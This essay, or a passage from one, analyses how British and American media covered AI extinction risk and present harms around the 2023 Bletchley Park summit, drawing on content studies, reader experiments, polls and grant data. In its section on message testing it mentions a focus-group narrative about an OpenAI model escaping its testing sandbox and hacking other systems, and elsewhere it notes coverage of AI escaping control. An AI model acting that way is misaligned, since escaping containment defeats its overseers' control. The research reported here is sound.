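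"Impending danger" is a much broader category than extinction. Its examples include an Independent headline in which Musk warns of "annihilation" and the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". By this standard, most of the headlines about Musk's conversation with Sunak might also count as "impending danger". Roe and Perkins did not report how many of the 248 headlines were about human survival, so their 37% cannot be compared directly with the 7.2%.

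The researchers had a separate theme for "negative capabilities", which they used mainly for failures that had already happened, such as a mayor threatening to sue because ChatGPT had claimed he was jailed for bribery. Only 77 headlines, or 11%, fell under this theme. British editors therefore ran about three headlines on possible future dangers for every one on a past failure. The Times had 51 in the first group and none in the second. The division between the two is approximate, because the researchers' written definition of "negative capabilities" also covers crimes people could commit with AI. Still, the preference for future danger was well established months before Sunak's summit.

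The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The collection ended on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it leaves out most stories about that statement.

Other researchers have tried to measure the mood of headlines rather than their subject. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) applied an index of "AI anxiety" to European and American newspapers, based on how far their coverage presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The index can help explain why a story feels threatening. It is less useful for separating existential risk from present harms in the Bletchley Park argument, because a hiring program that nobody can question might seem as opaque as a superintelligence.

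*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the analysis of 5,846 articles from popular news sites, also suggests that coverage can discuss danger without discussing extinction. The share containing some language of danger rose from 38% in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 45% in the six months after. In a closer reading of 400 sentences about danger, the researchers found that AI was the source of the threat much more often after the release. They attributed much of the change to specific abuses, such as AI-assisted fraud, and some of it to unspecified threats.

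### How a rare subject can lead the news

A subject can dominate the news for one week and still make up very little of three years' coverage. Allaham and colleagues studied 16,312 articles from a period of about 148 weeks, an average of about 110 a week. If the week of the summit produced five times as many, and half of them mentioned extinction, that would be about 275 articles. Readers would have seen the subject often that week, but those articles would make up less than 2% of the total.

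Classifying stories by headline also gives a different result from classifying them by full text, because a headline usually has room for only one danger and the text can mention several. The Independent's first story on Harris had "existential" in its headline and bias in its second paragraph. Its headline would make it an extreme-risk story, but its full text would put it in at least two categories. Extinction might therefore be more prominent than its share of articles suggests, particularly for people who read only the headlines.

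Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, ran into both problems in a pilot for a study of existential risk in British newspapers. She found that a single event could dominate headlines for several months, so she decided that two months of articles would be too few. Many articles containing her search terms also mentioned the subject only in passing, which suggests that even 7.2% may be too high an estimate of how often extinction was an article's main topic.

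In 2023, a writer for a University of Nottingham blog ran a simpler search of British newspapers and found about 200 articles on AI and existential risk, the earliest from 2007. That is very few for sixteen years, though the count depends heavily on the search terms. The most recent article, published before the summit, was a Times story headlined "US will join Sunak summit to rein in ‘existential’ AI risk".

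The timing of news also favours extreme risk during a summit. Every newsroom has the same event to cover on the same day, with a prime minister and a signed text to quote. Wrongful arrests and biased loan decisions come to light one at a time, in different towns, and often only after a reporter has spent months investigating. Over three years they can produce more articles than a summit without ever filling the front pages on the same day.

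### Britain and America compared

The first study by Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9% of European articles about AI's negative effects and 6.7% of North American ones. Because the researchers used only English-language news, these figures roughly compare Britain with the United States. British and Irish outlets supplied 87% of the European articles they downloaded, and American outlets supplied about 90% of the North American ones. The British press probably wrote about extinction slightly more often, but extinction was a minor subject in both countries.

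Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared the two countries directly in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). It used 12,385 articles from six countries, including 7,983 from the United States and 2,114 from Britain. The study covered the same dates as the first and used a similar method, but the researchers replaced their categories with seven from a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-4o performed much better with these, with an average score of 0.90 in a test on 300 summaries.

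| Type of risk | British articles | American articles |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 10.9% | 9.2% |

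The British and American columns are very similar except on misuse, where the British figure is seven points higher. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much, and a gap of about one point between samples of this size could easily be chance.

These categories cut across the division that mattered at Bletchley Park, between existential risk and present harms. "Misuse" includes biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but also scams, surveillance and fake sexual images. "AI system safety" includes both machines that pursue their own goals against human wishes and chatbots that work poorly. The British lead in misuse coverage could therefore reflect Sunak's worries about terrorists or the campaigners' worries about deepfakes, and sorting articles into these categories more accurately would not show which.

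The British figures also depend heavily on one newspaper. The Guardian, which is free to read online, supplied 38% of the British articles. Together with the Telegraph, The Independent and The Times, it supplied more than 70%. The largest American source was Forbes, followed by Fortune and Business Insider, all aimed mainly at readers interested in business. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their list this time, and free websites were easier to collect. The apparent national difference may partly be a difference between the Guardian and the American business press.

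### Left and right

There is some evidence that right-leaning outlets gave more attention to extinction and left-leaning ones to bias. In the first study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. An older study of six British outlets found a related division. Those on the right emphasised economics and geopolitics, while those on the left emphasised discrimination and privacy, according to the Reuters Institute's research summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

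In the second study by Allaham and colleagues, articles from right-biased American sites were more likely to discuss discrimination and toxicity than those from left-biased sites (36% versus 25%). Writers on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour. Writers on the left described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition match. A count of stories about bias would group all of these together, although the writers disagreed about who the victims were.

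Articles on the safety of AI systems differed in a similar way. The right-biased sites wrote about AI annihilating humanity or escaping control, while the left-biased sites wrote about ChatGPT's weak safeguards. The expected pattern held in these articles. But the study's "right" category consisted mostly of a few opinionated websites, such as Hot Air and NewsBusters. The study classed Fox Business as centre-right, so the results may not apply to larger conservative outlets.

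In Britain, Roe and Perkins found few significant differences between the headlines of left- and right-leaning papers in early 2023. "Impending danger" accounted for 32% of the Guardian's headlines and 34% of the Telegraph's. The Times had a higher share, at 47%, but so did the politically neutral Daily Star, at 50%. Roe and Perkins suggested that their smaller sample and short period might explain why they did not find the division reported by the earlier study. The division may also have faded. In 2018 AI was largely a business story, which conservative papers might naturally approach through economics, but by 2023 every paper was covering the same warnings from the same people.

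The expected pattern fits British opinion poorly. After the summit, for example, ConservativeHome, a website for members and supporters of Sunak's own party, published an article whose writer put present harms first but still favoured light regulation. The writer accused the summit of having "jettisoned real-world concerns in favour of sci-fi narratives" and wanted regulators to concentrate on unemployment, inequality and the quality of jobs, much like the unions that wrote to Sunak. But the writer also praised Britain's decision not to create a single AI regulator, and argued that new industries would replace lost jobs, as car manufacturing had replaced carriage-making.

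### Whose words make the news

The research the Reuters Institute summarized covered eight months of British reporting from well before ChatGPT's release. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Musk appeared in 12% of all articles.

Roe and Perkins cite the same research as evidence that British newspapers sensationalised existential threats. The institute's published key findings do not mention this. They describe newspapers that repeated companies' claims and presented AI products as solutions to public problems, with nearly 60% of articles about new products, announcements and initiatives. A later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, mentions a review of 30 studies, which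 similarly concluded that most of the research had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". For most of the years academics have studied it, AI news has been business news, led by neither existential risk nor present harms.

ChatGPT's release brought more politicians into AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found more language about leaders and more reported statements in the six months that followed. Among academics, reporters had relied on a small group. The paper cites an earlier study of British and American coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the media attention. Several of the scientists who warned of extinction in 2023 were among the most famous in their field, so reporters who already called the best-known scientists would have heard from them often.

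The large majority of the twenty headlines sampled from the summit week were about what heads of government, other senior politicians, a king and Musk said or did. None was about a union or campaign group, even though more than 100 organisations and individuals had written to Sunak that Monday. The people in the headlines could also decide when and where to speak. Horváthová, drawing on earlier research into news and power, lists this among the advantages that powerful institutions have over others seeking coverage.

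João Magalhães of the University of Manchester thinks journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist AI altogether. Stories about extinction or safer hiring software had little room for that position. He and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, just before the summit. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, he rejects the common complaint that reporters simply hyped AI. They often described conflict and uncertainty, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. But they treated its arrival as inevitable, which he says served the interests of large technology companies.

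## Whether talk of extinction drew attention from present harms

Many of the summit's critics called talk of extinction a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a prominent example from the journal Nature, whose editors urged people in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The argument that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms is strongest when it rests on limited attention and money, not on extinction being impossible. A newspaper has one front page, a minister may have an hour a week for AI, and a foundation has a fixed budget. People also copy each other's priorities. When famous scientists and a prime minister warn of extinction, reporters, officials and donors turn to that subject, and a man wrongly arrested by police finds it harder to get their attention. This happens even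 if governments already know how to prevent such arrests. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

This combines at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| What present harms might lose | What would show it |
|---|---|
| News space | Stories about present harms become rarer as stories about extinction become more common |
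| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Money | Funders give less to work on present harms than they otherwise would |
| Lawmakers' time | Governments drop or delay rules on present harms to work on extreme risks |

The claim that talk of extinction took news space from present harms is still unsettled. Counts of coverage show that only a minority of stories between 2022 and 2024 were about extinction, which limits how much space the subject can have taken overall. But they don't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when extinction was in the news. An extinction story might also have replaced one that had nothing to do with AI.

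### Three experiments on readers

Public concern is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

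Each study had a control group that read no headlines and three groups that each read five, with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would respond to the subject rather than the writing.

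Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. In the first study they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two questions, so they asked participants in the second study to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

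The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
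| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some low p-values by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

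Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance. Critics of extinction talk would predict such a fall, and it came from the only study with British participants. The larger third study did not reproduce it, but all its participants were American. Hoes and Gilardi fairly concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, though the words "do not distract" in their title are slightly stronger than their results support.

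Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

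### From five headlines to a year of news

A reader in 2023 might have seen extinction headlines for months, whereas participants read five and then answered questions. A small effect could fade by the next morning or build up with repetition. By February 2024, even the control group had lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and perhaps the summit's coverage. If those had already dulled participants' concern about bias, five more headlines might not have made much difference.

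Concern is also different from attention, because participants can give every harm a high score, while editors have to choose which stories to lead with. Agenda-setting is about which problems people put first, so rankings would test it better than separate ratings. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the earlier studies but relied on the ratings to judge whether people were distracted.

The participants in the experiments also had no say in who was invited to Bletchley Park. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To balance the experiments, it cites Domínguez Hernández and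 colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

### British opinion in 2023

Opinion polls cover longer periods than the experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of the news. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In February 2022, 7% chose robots or AI. By June 2023, after a spring of warnings about AI, 17% did, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). No other cause had risen, although more people still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The timing suggests that the warnings had an effect, but ChatGPT was also released during this period.

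Britons' attention to present harms barely changed during the months of preparation for Bletchley Park, even after the prime minister gave a speech about losing control of AI. In May, 17% said that when they thought about AI, they thought first of its risk to human survival, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs. In the week of the summit, the figures were 18% and 50%, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. This is better evidence about sustained coverage than the experiments provide, but the comparison begins after the pause letter, so it can't show whether the earliest warnings had already drawn attention from present harms.

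Neither YouGov article names an outside client. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), which used Ipsos' own panel, found in September that 19% of 5,098 British adults thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought it unlikely.

Three other polls had sponsors with a stake in the debate or a story to write:

- **The UK government:** Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation paid Deltapoll to survey nine countries, including 1,090 people in Britain. In nearly all of them, more than half were worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of AI.
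- **PoliticsHome:** The Westminster news site paid Savanta to survey 2,060 people. From a list of harms that included bias and inequality but not extinction, 73% were worried about crime and online safety, and 70% about employment.
- **ControlAI:** This group, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, paid YouGov. Of the voters polled, 60% wanted an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 86% wanted to ban deepfakes.

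The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the government published the day after Sunak's speech, highlighted three worries that match the summit's agenda. The list in PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* was closer to the campaigners' concerns. Neither set of findings compares extinction with present harms. The third poll, reported in ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), is the most revealing because its result went beyond its sponsor's main cause. The policy with the most support was a ban on something already hurting people.

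However, the public's everyday worries did not always match those of campaigners. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of existing research, found unease about using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits. But when the research group AI Impacts summarized American polls, the most prominent concerns were misinformation, automation and surveillance, while bias and loss of control were less prominent.

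Talk of extinction may also compete for attention more with other global problems than with bias. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the May 2023 statement on extinction. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities were more important, and this group was particularly likely to mention climate change.

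### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have come to doubt that warning of extinction is an effective way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted governments to reduce extreme risks but thought campaigners should start with something other than extinction. They noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the May statement and the Bletchley Park summit. They acknowledged that search data is a crude measure, but the public was probably not preoccupied with a subject it rarely looked up.

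A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

These results only partly favor present harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health were among the least persuasive, along with existential risk. People seem to have found messages more persuasive when they could picture the danger, whether or not it had arrived. Participants had to choose between messages, so even the lowest-ranked one might persuade people who see it alone. They also didn't have to act on the messages, such as by signing a petition or calling a politician.

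Making a danger seem closer may not be enough to alarm people either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told different groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The people given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later ones, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

Arguments about extinction can persuade people who listen to them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard University, where Soares gave a talk based on his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15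 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. An audience whose average estimate starts at about 50% is hardly typical, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms, so the survey can't show whether anyone became less worried about them.

British research suggests that blame and remedies also affect how well a message works. For *UK Compass*, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 and tested five policy messages. The most effective messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. The May 2023 statement on extinction included neither a culprit nor a specific remedy, so it may have given the public little to act on. Respondents found biological weapons frightening but remote, while they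 both feared and expected the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a narrative that combined both kinds of warning and worked with all the groups tested. The American firm ran the tests, in which people show their reactions continuously as they hear a message, with groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The narrative began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed testing environment) and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophes. These were focus groups, so they can't show how many voters would respond the same way. In this narrative, present harms lead people towards extreme risks, which is almost the reverse of what the distraction argument describes.

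### Searches, grants and laws

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the existential-risk camp, looked for signs that money or political attention had moved away from present harms. He began with Google searches since January 2022 for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. He estimated how searches for each topic changed with searches about existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI.

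Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and those for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by about 0.1. Grunewald treated only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, although his margins of error excluded zero for both declines.

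He then checked grants from two large American foundations. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years and then $1.1 million over two. He also found that members of Congress had introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections since the spring, and that Biden's order covered bias and lost jobs.

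Each part of this evidence is weak, as Grunewald acknowledged. His search estimates hold only if no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, and he thought some probably did. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may have started before extinction was in the news. Introducing a bill takes a politician little effort. He was also writing within weeks of the summit, too early to see a lasting change, and rising grants don't show how much these groups would have received without the talk of extinction. His data makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely, but can't rule out a slower loss.

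*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) used Grunewald's findings in a philosophical reply to the distraction argument. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper divided the argument into steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy, and makes companies and politicians concentrate on future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention from present harms.

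They found little evidence that extinction talk had caused any of this. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have influence in many industries where nobody discusses extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. To show that companies discuss present harms, they cited Google's chief executive calling biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable". This is a poor example, because a company apologising for an embarrassing product may say something different when it lobbies a minister.

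Swoboda and colleagues accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing about a system that escapes control. Money spent on one problem then could not be spent on the other.

When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had reviewed the British government's discussion paper, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had decided this more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. Since Biden's order, he said, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

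### Seats and priorities

Some critics were concerned about power, which surveys of readers don't measure. They thought present harms had lost out in who attended meetings and what governments agreed to do afterwards. In 2024, Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology strategist, looked back on what she called the "Great AI Safety Hype Roadshow". According to the University of Glasgow's *AI narratives* (2024), she argued that the dramatic story of existential risk had given technology leaders more influence and diverted attention from current harms. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that policymakers still often overlooked the public's views.

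The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for this version of the argument, because a two-day meeting has limited time and seats. Three of the four roundtables on risk were about frontier dangers, and governments left with a programme of work on those dangers but none on bias. Even Grunewald counted the agenda as some evidence of crowding out.

He and Swoboda's group both replied that an international summit should deal with global threats, much as a climate summit focuses on warming rather than the loss of local habitats. The comparison only partly works, because a biased hiring program can also be a global problem if one company sells it in dozens of countries.

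A better defence is that British officials designed the summit around frontier AI, and without the fear of extreme risks they would probably have held no summit, rather than one about discrimination. The campaigners would then have had no event to protest against, and Harris would have had no reason to give her speech in London that day. The summit therefore probably brought present harms more news coverage that week than they would otherwise have had. But present harms received much less of the governments' subsequent work, which mattered more than coverage to the people making the complaint.

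A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 paper on AI and the global South. But the near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, and Sunak had also warned about most of these in his speech. The paper argues that a debate between distant and immediate harms, as rich countries define them, still leaves out much of the world. It gives the example of Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were doing damage before large language models existed.
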